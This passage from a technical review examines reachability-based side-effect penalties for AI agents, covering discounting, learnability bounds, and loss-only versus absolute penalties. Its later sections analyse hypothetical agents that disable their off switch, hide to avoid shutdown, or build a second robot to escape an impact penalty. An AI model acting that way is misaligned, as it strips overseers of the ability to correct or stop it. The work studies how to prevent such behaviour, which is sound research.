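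A "yes" is guaranteed to be correct only if the values are exact. Hsu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the values for a simulated car with a limited turning rate. The rate of false successes, where the value indicated success but the learned policy failed, was 6.6% for a more agile car and 7.9% for a less agile one. In a lunar landing task, it was 20%. They propose running the learned policy in a simulator first and trusting the outcome instead of the value, which rules out false successes if the simulator is accurate.

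Whether overlooking a state is safe depends on the target. If the agent is meant to reach the target, overlooking some states only makes it too cautious. Akametalu and colleagues mainly consider targets that the agent should avoid. The overlooked states are then ones from which the agent cannot avoid eventually reaching the target, though not immediately, and the method counts them as safe.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) compared discount rates and found errors in this direction. In its example, a motor has to keep a pendulum nearly upright despite random disturbances. The paper computed, without discounting, the highest probability of staying within the allowed angles and speeds forever. Applying a cutoff to this probability gives a safe set for any required level of safety. At a cutoff of 1, the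 set contains the states from which the pendulum can stay within limits with certainty.

They then plotted this last set against the discounted approximation of Akametalu and colleagues. At discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per second, or about 0.99 and 0.98 per step, the approximation extended slightly beyond the true safe set, and at 0.3 it extended clearly further. Every policy that starts from one of the extra states has some chance of eventually leaving the limits. The formula above gives a deadline of at most 6.9 seconds at a rate of 0.1 and 2.3 seconds at 0.3, so a pendulum that is bound to fall later than that can look safe. Omidi and colleagues don't report the sets' sizes, so the plot shows the direction of the error but not how many states it affects. A rate of 0 gave the closest match, but at that rate the update is no longer guaranteed to have a unique solution.

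## What can be learned from samples about eventual reachability

Discounting undervalues distant states. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 avoids this but creates two problems for an agent that learns about its environment from experience. The undiscounted equation can have wrong solutions as well as the right one, and no fixed amount of experience guarantees a nearly correct answer.

### How discounting makes the equation solvable

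An agent usually computes reachability by starting with a guess for every state and applying the recursive equation over and over. Take two different sets of guesses, $U$ and $V$, and update both once, giving $U'$ and $V'$. Then

$$\max_x \lvert U'(x)-V'(x)\rvert \;\le\; \gamma\,\max_x \lvert U(x)-V(x)\rvert .$$

Each new value is $\gamma$ times an average of old values under the best action. Neither averaging nor choosing the best action can increase the largest difference between two sets of values, so the update is a contraction. Updating a solution $V$ leaves it unchanged, so each round multiplies the largest error in $U$ by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 1 falls below 0.01 within 459 rounds, and at 0.999 within 4,603. There can be only one solution, since two solutions would differ by at most $\gamma$ times their own difference.

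At $\gamma = 1$ the factor is 1, and the guesses need not get any closer. In an example from Palasamudram and colleagues, an agent reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise enters the first of two rooms and walks back and forth between them forever. The undiscounted equation requires only that the two rooms have equal values. If that value is $c$, the starting state gets $\tfrac12+\tfrac12c$. The correct solution is $c=0$, which gives 1/2, but $c=1$ also satisfies the equation and gives 1.

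Reachability is always the smallest solution, so a program that starts its guesses at 0 approaches it from below. This only partly solves the problem for a learning agent. Suppose an early error in its data makes the target seem reachable from the rooms, and both values rise to 0.4. After the agent corrects the error, each room still gets its value of 0.4 from the other, whereas with discounting both values would decay to 0. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore reset all values whenever they recompute them. They also merge the two rooms into a single state and set its value to 0, which removes the wrong solutions but is correct only if the rooms really have no exit.

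### What a finite sample cannot establish

Suppose the agent has taken a thousand steps in the two rooms without getting out. There may be no exit, or each step may have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the target. In the second case, a thousand steps would miss the target 99.9% of the time. The undiscounted reachability of the target from the rooms is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

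In learning theory, an algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, it finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of samples that one can calculate in advance. This number may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

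Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no PAC algorithm exists for eventual reachability. Their proof uses a pair of environments. In the first, action 1 moves the agent to the target with probability $p$, and action 2 moves it to a dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions. In both, an agent that keeps repeating the right action reaches the target with certainty, while one that keeps repeating the wrong action never reaches it.

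Until the agent has seen a transition out of the starting state, the two environments look identical, and whatever policy it picks must do badly in at least one of them. The chance that $N$ samples contain no such transition is at least $(1-p)^N$. A failure probability of at most $\delta$ therefore requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 160 samples if $p$ is 0.01 and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no value of $N$ works for every environment. The bound holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without travelling there.

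Yang and colleagues prove that a requirement in linear temporal logic has a PAC algorithm exactly when, for some fixed N, the first N steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the target within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "reach the target eventually" does not. Deadlines therefore make a requirement learnable, although they also make thresholds a poor approximation of eventual reachability. Alur and colleagues show that safety requirements have no PAC algorithm either. Their theorem about translating reachability into discounted rewards relies on the same sensitivity to tiny probabilities.

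The result rules out a guarantee given in advance, but an agent can still succeed in a particular environment. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on their pair of environments with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose towards 1 as the number of samples grew. Smaller values of $p$ required more samples, so someone who doesn't know $p$ can't tell whether the agent has had enough.

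### What discounting gives up in exchange

Discounted objectives do have PAC algorithms. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, prove this for a version of linear temporal logic in which satisfying a requirement later counts for less. They cut the problem off after a fixed number of steps, since later steps barely affect a discounted value, and apply a known PAC algorithm to what remains.

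For the pair of environments above, with $p$ at one in a million and $\gamma = 0.99$, this guarantee is nearly useless. The best policy has a discounted value of about 0.0001, so every policy, including one that never reaches the target, is within about 0.0001 of the best. The agent can therefore meet the guarantee without learning which action is right.

Even when an agent has seen all the relevant transitions, a $\gamma$ close to 1 magnifies sampling error, just as it magnifies the error of an approximate solution. If errors in the estimated transition probabilities change the expected value of the next state by at most $\eta$, discounted reachability is off by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the earlier bound on the error due to discounting gives

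$$\lvert \hat R_\gamma - R_1\rvert \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma} + (1-\gamma)\,T,$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the estimate and $T$ is the expected hitting time in the earlier bound. The right-hand side is smallest at $1-\gamma = \sqrt{\eta/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\eta T}$. If $\eta$ is 0.0001 and $T$ is 100 steps, the best choice is $\gamma = 0.999$, which guarantees an error of at most 0.2. Halving this guarantee requires an $\eta$ four times smaller and therefore about sixteen times as many samples, because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual error may be much smaller. But they suggest that an agent with little data should use a lower discount factor than one with a lot.

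### Ways back to the undiscounted target

The impossibility proof works only if $p$ can be arbitrarily small. If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, then not seeing a transition becomes evidence that it doesn't exist. After the agent tries an action $n$ times, the chance of missing a given possible outcome is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, this bound falls below 1% after 459 tries. PAC algorithms for reachability exist under this assumption, including one from 2019 by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger on which Palasamudram and colleagues build. But $p_{\min}$ has to be supplied to the algorithm, and the guarantee no longer holds if the supplied value exceeds the true minimum.

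Another approach sets no fixed number of samples and requires only that the agent eventually learn an optimal policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) solve a sequence of discounted problems. At stage $k$, they run a PAC algorithm with discount factor $1-1/k$, error tolerance $1/k$ and failure probability $1/k^2$. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The discount factor also eventually becomes high enough for the environment. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore optimal.

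When that stage comes depends on the environment. In the earlier choice between a gamble with a 1% success rate and a waiting room with a one-in-a-million chance per step of reaching the target, waiting has the higher discounted value only from about stage 10,100. Le and colleagues give no bound on the time needed, and an agent without further knowledge can't tell when it has passed that stage.

Palasamudram and colleagues (2026) guess $p_{\min}$ instead of raising a discount factor. At stage $k$, their algorithm uses $1/2^k$ as its guess for $p_{\min}$, as its error tolerance and as its failure probability. Each stage has three steps:

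1. The agent simulates many runs from the starting state, mostly taking the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes random ones, and counts the transitions.
2. It subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency and merges every group of states that, judging by the current guess for $p_{\min}$, it can stay in forever.
3. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the reachability of the target, treating the leftover probability as failure in one and success in the other, and extracts a policy.

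Once $1/2^k$ is below the true $p_{\min}$, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Once it is also below $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$, the smallest gap between an optimal and a suboptimal policy, any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some stage.

Palasamudram and colleagues present this as stronger than the 2024 result, which they describe as convergence in value only. But Le and colleagues also prove that, from some stage on, every policy is optimal. This requires the policies to be deterministic, since a randomizing policy could keep taking a bad action with ever smaller probability. The newer analysis does link the critical stage to properties of the environment. It gives an extremely small lower bound on $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$. For ten states, two actions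 and transition probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1, the bound is $2^{-100}$, which would put the guarantee at stage 100.

The number of samples is an even larger obstacle. If the agent may need ten steps, the guess for $p_{\min}$ is 1/2, the tolerance is 0.1 and the failure probability per transition is 0.01, the formula in the proof requires about 1.8 trillion samples of each relevant action. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number of simulations "astronomically large". Their implementation uses a much smaller number, which grows with the square of $k$, so their experiments don't test the algorithm that has the guarantee.

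The simplified version found policies with success rates within 0.01 of the best possible on nine standard verification benchmarks, with ten trials each. The policies settled at a median of stage 2, and at stage 7 in the slowest case. The number of samples needed ranged from 55, for an environment with seven states, to 569 million. One benchmark is a weak test because its best possible success rate rounds to 0.00, so any policy would have matched it.

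A penalty requires the reachability value itself, which is the probability that the best policy reaches the state. An agent can take much longer to learn this value than to learn the policy. On the dining philosophers benchmark, a standard problem about processes that share resources, the policy settled at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16.

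### Discounting visits instead of time

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, study tasks in which the agent should visit a set of target states infinitely often, with a reward of 1 per visit. Their eventual discounting applies the discount factor only at visits, so the first visit is worth 1, the second $\gamma$ and the third $\gamma^2$, no matter how much time passes between them.

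An example adapted from *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference. Action $a$ always leads to a cycle that visits the target every second step. Action $b$ leads with probability 0.99 to a cycle that visits the target at every step, and with probability 0.01 to a trap, so only $a$ is certain to succeed.

| | Formula for $a$ | Formula for $b$ | $a$ at $\gamma=0.99$ | $b$ at $\gamma=0.99$ |
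| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discounting | $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ | $0.99/(1-\gamma)$ | 50.3 | 99 |
| Eventual discounting | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $0.99/(1-\gamma)$ | 100 | 99 |

Ordinary discounting ranks the risky action higher at every $\gamma$ above about 0.01 because it rewards frequent visits, so moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 doesn't help. $R_\gamma$ counts only the first arrival, so it would rank $a$ higher here.

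Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy their method ranks highest falls short of the best success probability by at most $2\ln(1/\gamma)\,O$, where $O$ is the largest average number of target visits that any policy makes on runs that eventually fail. If $O$ is 10, the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 0.2. The bound becomes useless if some policies visit the target thousands of times before failing, because such policies look almost the same as successful ones.

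For plain reachability, eventual discounting ranks policies exactly by eventual reachability at every $\gamma$. Suppose the agent stays in the target once it arrives. A run that arrives then earns $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ however late it is, and a run that never arrives earns 0, so the expected total is $R_1/(1-\gamma)$. But eventual discounting also has the same problems as $R_1$. Outside the target the update has a factor of 1, so it isn't a contraction, and the two rooms again have many solutions. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that learning with a PAC guarantee remains impossible in general. Their experiments compare learning with and without a technique for reusing past experience, but use eventual discounting in both cases, so they don't test the discounting itself.

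Jackermeier and Abate use ordinary discounting for their own agents, although they know it can lower the chance of success, because they consider speed important in practice. Eventual discounting gives the same score to a policy that arrives in ten steps and one that takes a million.

### From one target to all pairs of states

The guarantees of Yang, Le, Palasamudram, Voloshin and their colleagues apply to learning one policy for one task. An agent with a single target can ignore most of its environment. For example, on a benchmark with 27,766 states, Palasamudram and colleagues found an optimal policy after visiting 3.9% of them. Relative reachability, however, compares how reachable every state is from the current state and from the baseline, and both change as the agent moves. An agent that could end up anywhere would need values for all pairs of states, about 771 million on this benchmark.

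The number of samples need not grow in proportion to the number of targets, because an agent that estimates transition probabilities can use the same estimates for every target. Computation does grow, because the agent must solve the recursive equation once per target. The data also have to cover the whole environment, including what lies behind one-way doors. To learn what is still reachable after a vase breaks, an agent has to break a vase or practise in a simulator. Yang et al. and Palasamudram et al. both let the agent reset to its starting state, which may be impossible in the real world.

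Sampling the targets reduces the computation. Each state's truncated difference lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average over 738 randomly chosen targets has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.05 of the average over all states, however many states there are. With ten targets, the number of goal states that Krakovna and colleagues sampled, the same inequality guarantees only a margin of 0.43.

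An agent can train one neural network that takes the target as an input, instead of solving for each target separately. Jackermeier and Abate do this for tasks in linear temporal logic, and their network can be applied to tasks it was not trained on. They extend the bound of Voloshin and colleagues to many tasks, but only for the average over a distribution of tasks, so a policy could satisfy the bound and still fail badly on a rare task.

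Estimation errors also distort the penalty, because the truncated difference keeps positive errors and drops negative ones. Suppose an action leaves every state as reachable as before, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average truncated difference is then about 0.0056 instead of 0. With $\beta = 300$, the agent receives a penalty of about 1.7 for a harmless action. With the stepwise baseline, it receives no penalty for standing still, because the comparison is between a state and itself. Errors in neighbouring states are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

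Missing a single transition can cause a larger error. Suppose an environment has two halves of 5,000 states each. The agent can move freely within each half but can cross from left to right only at one spot, with a one-in-a-million chance per try. If the sample contains no crossing, the estimate of $R_1$ is 0 instead of 1 for all 25 million pairs that lead from left to right. If an agent on the left then seals the crossing, it can no longer reach half of all states, but its estimated penalty is 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimated penalty is also 0, which is nearly correct because the true discounted penalty is at most 0.00005. The discounted penalty is easy to estimate here only because it gives almost no weight to losing half of the environment.

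## Counting only losses or all changes

A penalty can count only losses of reachability, as the truncated difference does, or both losses and gains, as the absolute difference does. In a deterministic environment without discounting, both forms compare two sets of reachable states.

### The two forms as sets

Let $A$ be the set of states the agent can reach from the baseline $b$, and $C$ the set it can reach from its current state $c$. With $n$ states of equal weight, the penalties are

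$$d_{\text{trunc}} = \frac{\lvert A\setminus C\rvert}{n}, \qquad d_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\lvert A\setminus C\rvert+\lvert C\setminus A\rvert}{n},$$

where $A\setminus C$ contains the states lost and $C\setminus A$ the states gained. The truncated penalty is zero exactly when every state reachable from the baseline is still reachable. The absolute penalty is zero only when the two sets are equal.

Suppose an agent is on a platform and a train is about to leave. If the agent boards, it can reach 20 states along the line but can never return to the platform. If it does nothing, the train leaves and the agent stays on the empty platform permanently. Compared with doing nothing, boarding loses 1 state and gains 20, so the truncated penalty is $1/n$ and the absolute penalty is $21/n$. With $n = 100$ and $\beta = 300$, multiplying by $\beta$ gives penalties of 3 and 63. If boarding is worth 10 for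 the agent's task, the agent boards under the truncated penalty but stays on the platform under the absolute one.

| Change relative to the baseline | Losses only | All changes | Gains only | Losses minus gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 lost, 20 gained | $1/n$ | $21/n$ | $20/n$ | $-19/n$ |
| 1 lost, 1 gained | $1/n$ | $2/n$ | $1/n$ | $0$ |
| 20 lost, none gained | $20/n$ | $20/n$ | $0$ | $20/n$ |
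| None lost, 20 gained | $0$ | $20/n$ | $20/n$ | $-20/n$ |

The requirement that a state $s$ can still be reached concerns only losses, so the truncated form matches it. The absolute form can be positive when the agent has lost nothing, and its value can be the same whether the agent lost 20 states or gained them.

In a deterministic environment, any state an agent can reach now was also reachable earlier, because the agent could have gone to its present state first and continued from there. So a state counts as gained only if doing nothing would have lost it, as with the stations along the railway line. If the baseline is the starting state, there are no gains and the two forms agree. They also agree under the inaction baselines if the environment changes only when the agent acts.

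Reachability can also increase by chance. In the example where the door jams forever after one failed push, the room behind it has $R_1 = 1/2$ before the push and 1 after a successful push. The absolute form penalizes the agent for this increase.

### Losses that a total can hide

Both forms compare the states one by one, then add up the results. If a designer instead subtracts total gains from total losses, boarding the train earns a bonus of $19/n$ because the gains outweigh the loss of the platform. Replacing negative totals with 0 removes the bonus, but losing the platform still carries no penalty.

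Any single measure of control has the same defect. The best-known such measure, empowerment, is the highest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state. In a deterministic environment, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after a given number of steps. An agent that could reach 20 states has an empowerment of about 4.3 bits, whichever 20 they are. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalizing a drop in empowerment and found that this would miss some side effects. For example, an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase may have as much empowerment as before. They also point out that an agent that maximizes empowerment would have a reason to interfere with people's irreversible actions.

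Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proposes a measure of power that he considers better, based on how well an agent could pursue a range of goals. But this measure averages over goals, so it can also stay constant when the agent becomes less able to pursue one goal and more able to pursue another.

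*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids this by starting from set inclusion. It defines one situation as giving an agent at least as much power as another if the first offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the second offers. In the deterministic case, this is the condition for a truncated penalty of zero. If each situation offers something the other lacks, as with the platform and the train, neither gives more power in this sense.

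The same paper notes that an agent with the larger set can always expect at least as much utility. This supports counting only losses when the aim is to keep future tasks possible. If the truncated penalty is zero, the agent can do at least as well at any later task that depends only on which state it finally reaches.

### Moving closer as a change

With discounting, the two forms differ even if nothing happens unless the agent acts, because each step brings some states closer. Consider a corridor of 101 squares with the agent at the left end, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and the stepwise inaction baseline. When the agent takes one step to the right, the reachability of the square it has left falls by 0.01. The other 100 squares all become easier to reach, by a total of

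$$\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(\gamma_r^{\,j-1}-\gamma_r^{\,j}\right) = 1-\gamma_r^{100} \approx 0.634.$$

The truncated sum is therefore 0.01 and the absolute sum is 0.644. With weights of $1/101$ and $\beta = 300$, the penalty for the step is 0.03 in the truncated form and 1.9 in the absolute form. The truncated penalty rises as the agent moves along the corridor, because more squares lie behind it. Over the whole walk, the truncated penalties add up to about 111 and the absolute penalties to about 221, although the agent could turn round at any time. Without discounting, both totals are zero.

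Attainable utilities behave similarly. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors led to large penalties for movement, because attainable utilities then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

### The argument from shutdown

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains initially seems confusing, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to pursue the correct goal. They penalize gains anyway because people must also remain able to correct the agent. Suppose an agent predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. If it hides in the factory instead, it stays able to pursue almost any goal, an ability it would have lost in the baseline. Hiding therefore produces only gains relative to the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from hiding.

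Shutdown has the same structure as the train. The baseline is the off state, from which the agent can reach no other state. If the agent disables its switch for good, it loses access to the off state and gains access to all the states in which it keeps running. If it only hides and could still be switched off later, it loses nothing.

In the earlier off-switch example, where the only auxiliary reward is for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 with a one-step comparison and 250 with a comparison that extends past the time of shutdown. By Turner and colleagues' definition, the one-step penalty should be 0, because the agent also earns 1 while it waits. Under the truncated form, the penalty is 0 with both comparisons.

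These numbers matter only relative to the task reward. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the attainable utility of doing nothing, about 250 here, and multiply it by $\lambda = 0.67$. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which removes all attainable utility and so adds a penalty of 0.67. With the one-step comparison, disabling the switch adds a penalty of at most 0.003, so the total is about 0.33 and the agent disables it. With the longer comparison, disabling the switch adds a further penalty of 0.67, so the total is −0.34 and the agent lets people shut it down. Counting gains therefore stops the agent from disabling the switch only if the comparison also extends far enough into the future.

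Turner's 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* says that the absolute form also discourages an agent from shutting itself down when people would have left it on. If people will shut the agent down with probability $p$, disabling the switch raises the expected survival value by $250p$, and shutting itself down lowers it by $250(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, the absolute form gives both actions a penalty of 125.

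At $p = 0.01$, the same formula gives a penalty of only 2.5 for disabling the switch. Once the switch is disabled, the agent would stay on even if it did nothing, so with the stepwise baseline it gets no further penalty when people later try to use the switch. This is a weakness, because an agent could disable its switch for a small total penalty while nobody seems likely to press it. In an example in the 2018 essay, an agent that considered shutdown unlikely leaves the switch alone, then sees a person preparing to use it and faces a much larger penalty for resisting. The larger penalty protects the switch only if the earlier, smaller one was enough to deter the agent.

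### The cost to useful changes

Krakovna and colleagues object that penalizing all changes can obstruct desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make the broader point that the size of an effect doesn't show whether it is negative, neutral or positive, so they argue that a measure of deviation needs some notion of an effect's value.

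Without discounting, the objection applies mainly to urgent work. An agent that tidies a shelf gains no new states if it could have tidied the shelf just as well tomorrow. But if the agent puts out a fire in a building, it gains every state in which the building still stands, because doing nothing would have lost them. If these are 1,000 of 10,000 states, the absolute form with $\beta = 300$ penalizes the rescue by at least 30. The truncated form penalizes only what the rescue uses up, such as the water. With discounting, the absolute form also penalizes non-urgent improvements, since they bring useful states closer.

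A designer can lower $\beta$ to permit such work, but this also weakens the protection against harm. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner said that competition would push companies to allow their systems more and more impact, and he expected some to go too far. A penalty that blocks useful work would add to this pressure.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still uses the absolute form, on the grounds that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities.

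The shutdown argument and the objection are hard to reconcile because the penalty does not distinguish resisting shutdown from putting out a fire. In both cases the agent keeps states reachable that inaction would have lost. If the number of states is the same, no choice of $f$ can permit one and forbid the other, since $f$ depends only on the differences in value. The designer would need information about what caused the baseline to change. On AXRP, the interviewer Daniel Filan suggested distinguishing the actions of people, which an agent should respect, from the effects of wind. Turner agreed that the stepwise baseline does not make this distinction and did not yet know a clean way to make it.

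### Counting only gains

Some later work counts only gains. Its formulas are easy to confuse with relative reachability because both use $\max(d,0)$. Relative reachability sets $d$ to the baseline value minus the current value, which penalizes losses, while the later work reverses the subtraction to penalize gains.

One gains-only version of attainable utility preservation uses the agent's own task reward $R$ as the only auxiliary reward. Its penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

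$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid\varnothing],\,0\right)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $V_R(s)$ is the best total task reward the agent could obtain from $s$. The numerator is the increase in what the agent could still earn later, compared with doing nothing for one step. It leaves out the reward for the current step, so that the agent pays for becoming more powerful but not for making progress. The denominator is what the agent gives up by idling for that step. Without it, a very capable agent could gain a lot of power for almost no penalty, because one idle step would barely reduce its prospects.

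There are two reasons to ignore losses here. A cautious agent often has to give up opportunities to earn more task reward, and it shouldn't be penalized for doing so. It also shouldn't be penalized for using up an opportunity that exists only once, such as delivering a parcel.

A gains-only penalty doesn't approximate eventual reachability. In the set-based reading it equals $\lvert C\setminus A\rvert/n$, which is zero for an agent that breaks every vase. Using it makes sense if catastrophes come mostly from agents that acquire power and some other safeguard deals with ordinary breakage.

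### Whose options the penalty measures

Every form discussed so far measures what the agent can reach. Suppose a librarian is about to collect the only key to an archive. If the agent takes the key first, it gains access to the archive and the librarian loses access. The truncated penalty without discounting is zero, because the agent could still return to the baseline by handing over the key. The absolute form, however, penalizes the agent for gaining access.

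The absolute form can also miss people's losses. Suppose the agent already has a key and changes the lock so that only its own key works. It can still let people in or change the lock back, so it can reach the same states as before and both penalties are zero. Likewise, an agent that disconnects people's off switch but keeps a working command to turn itself off can still reach the off state, so giving that state a large weight wouldn't protect people's ability to turn the agent off.

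Filan asked Turner on AXRP why the method measures the robot's abilities when the loss of a vase matters to people. Turner answered that this was in large part for convenience, since it is hard to specify which actions a person can take. Turner also argued that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. This argument assumes that the robot's ability to pursue a goal reflects how well people would do, which Turner acknowledged is not always true. *Towards a New Impact Measure* similarly uses the agent's attainable utilities as a stand-in for humanity's.

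Other proposals directly measure the options that other people or agents have. *Be Considerate* (2021) includes a reward for the options available to other agents when an episode ends, where an option is a course of action that can begin only in certain states. If all options have equal weight, the reward is proportional to the number that can begin in the final state. A designer can count only the options that were available at the start, which encourages the acting agent to preserve them without rewarding it for adding new ones.

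*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) assigns each person a level of power and combines these into a total. One of its axioms is that some losses to one person cannot be made up by any gain to another who is equally powerful. An ordinary sum violates this axiom, but a sum of $-1/I$, where $I$ is a person's power, satisfies it. If two people each have a power of 1, reducing one to 0.4 lowers the sum by 1.5, while raising the other without limit adds less than 1, so the total still falls. But each person's power is a single number, which can stay the same when that person loses some options and gains others.

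### Building a second agent

An agent may be able to avoid a penalty on its own abilities by building another agent. *Towards a New Impact Measure* argued that this wouldn't work, because the agent would be penalized about as much for creating a powerful successor as for being powerful itself. Stuart Armstrong disputes this in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

Armstrong's example is a gridworld with two buttons. The first robot to step on the blue button earns the task reward, and the first to step on the red button earns an auxiliary reward, used only to define the penalty. The agent starts 8 steps from the red button, so its initial attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is $\gamma^8$. The agent can assemble a second robot from nearby parts.

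Suppose first that the penalty counts only gains and the baseline is inaction from the start. The agent is then penalized whenever it is less than 8 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 steps but passes close to the red one, and the route that avoids the penalty takes 28. A second robot can take the direct route without penalty, because the penalty measures how quickly the *first* agent could get the red button pressed. Building the robot is therefore faster than taking the long route if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted task reward is about 0.87 with 5 turns of building, compared with 0.75 for the long route.

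This works only if the agent gives up control of the second robot. If the agent could order the robot onto the red button, its attainable utility would rise as the robot approached. The robot must also not press the red button on its own, since the agent could then obtain the auxiliary reward by waiting. The penalty therefore still restricts the second robot's actions but no longer limits its abilities.

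With the same baseline, a penalty on losses works much better. In Armstrong's version of this case, the agent has to give its own legs to the second robot. It could then no longer reach the red button and would be penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty if the second robot obeys the agent's orders, but then the agent has kept its abilities, as the penalty is meant to ensure.

The absolute form imposes both conditions. Armstrong's solution is a second robot that presses the red button when ordered to, but always takes exactly 8 turns. The first agent's attainable utility then stays at $\gamma^8$, and the robot can still do many other things. With many auxiliary rewards, the robot has to satisfy many such conditions at once. Armstrong expects a capable agent to manage this, and notes that it only needs to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it.

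With the stepwise baseline, the agent can avoid both gains-only and loss-only penalties by building a second robot. Once the robot exists, the first agent does nothing, so its state always equals the baseline and it receives no penalty. Only building the robot could be penalized, and if the robot waits two turns before it acts, switching it on doesn't immediately change what the first agent could achieve. Under a loss-only reachability penalty without rollouts, the robot could then break every vase in the room without any penalty to the agent. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the agent would be penalized for each broken vase.

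Rollouts help only if they use the right policy. If the assumed policy differs from what the first agent will actually do, the second robot can behave well until the first agent departs from that policy, then do as it likes. If the rollouts assume inaction and the agent does nothing, the robot can't distinguish the agent's actual behaviour from the assumed policy. Armstrong concludes that the result is in effect an inaction baseline dating from the robot's creation, with the restrictions that brings.

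Another answer is to use the task reward as the auxiliary reward, as in the gains-only formula above. A helper that makes the agent better at its task then directly raises the quantity that the penalty measures. With a one-step comparison, however, the agent can program the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if it finishes building the helper on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the penalty is zero.

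Armstrong argues that all of this happens because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. It may not even need a second robot. If it can make itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without becoming more able to press it.

### Separate weights for losses and gains

Whether a penalty tracks eventual reachability and whether it makes an agent safer are different questions, and the absolute form ties them together by giving losses and gains the same weight. A designer could instead use

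$$\beta_L\max(d,0)+\beta_G\max(-d,0),$$

where $d$ is the baseline value minus the current value. The first term measures lost reachability, and the second discourages the agent from acquiring or keeping abilities that inaction would have taken away. Setting $\beta_G = 0$ gives the truncated form, and equal weights give the absolute one. With $n = 100$, $\beta_L = 300$ and $\beta_G = 30$, boarding the train costs $3 + 6 = 9$, so the agent boards for a task gain of 10.

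A small $\beta_G$ lowers the penalty for rescues, but it lowers the penalty for resisting shutdown by the same proportion. A designer who has another way to keep the agent under control can set $\beta_G$ to 0, while one who relies on the penalty for control needs a large $\beta_G$.

When the baseline is inaction from the start, Armstrong's constructions with a second agent mostly defeat the term for gains but leave the term for losses intact. Armstrong therefore considers the problem more serious for attainable utility preservation, which aims to limit an agent's power, than for relative reachability, which aims to keep states within reach. Turner writes that the thesis presents no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

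## Gridworld experiments on discounting and on the form of the difference

Two groups of researchers have tested the effects of discounting and the form of the difference in small gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties with and without discounting and with both forms of the difference. Turner and colleagues ran an ablation study of attainable utility preservation, changing one part of the method at a time. In most environments, neither choice affected what the agent did. The exceptions were an environment with a vase on a conveyor belt and one with an off switch.

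The conveyor belt comes from an earlier experiment described by the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt. In the other, the belt carries a sushi dish, and the agent earns nothing for touching it. An agent with a low-impact penalty rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt, and an agent with an irreversibility penalty took the sushi. The agent with a relative reachability penalty neither put the vase back nor took the sushi. In later experiments, this success depended on the discount factor, the baseline and the form of the difference.

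### How the two groups set up their tests

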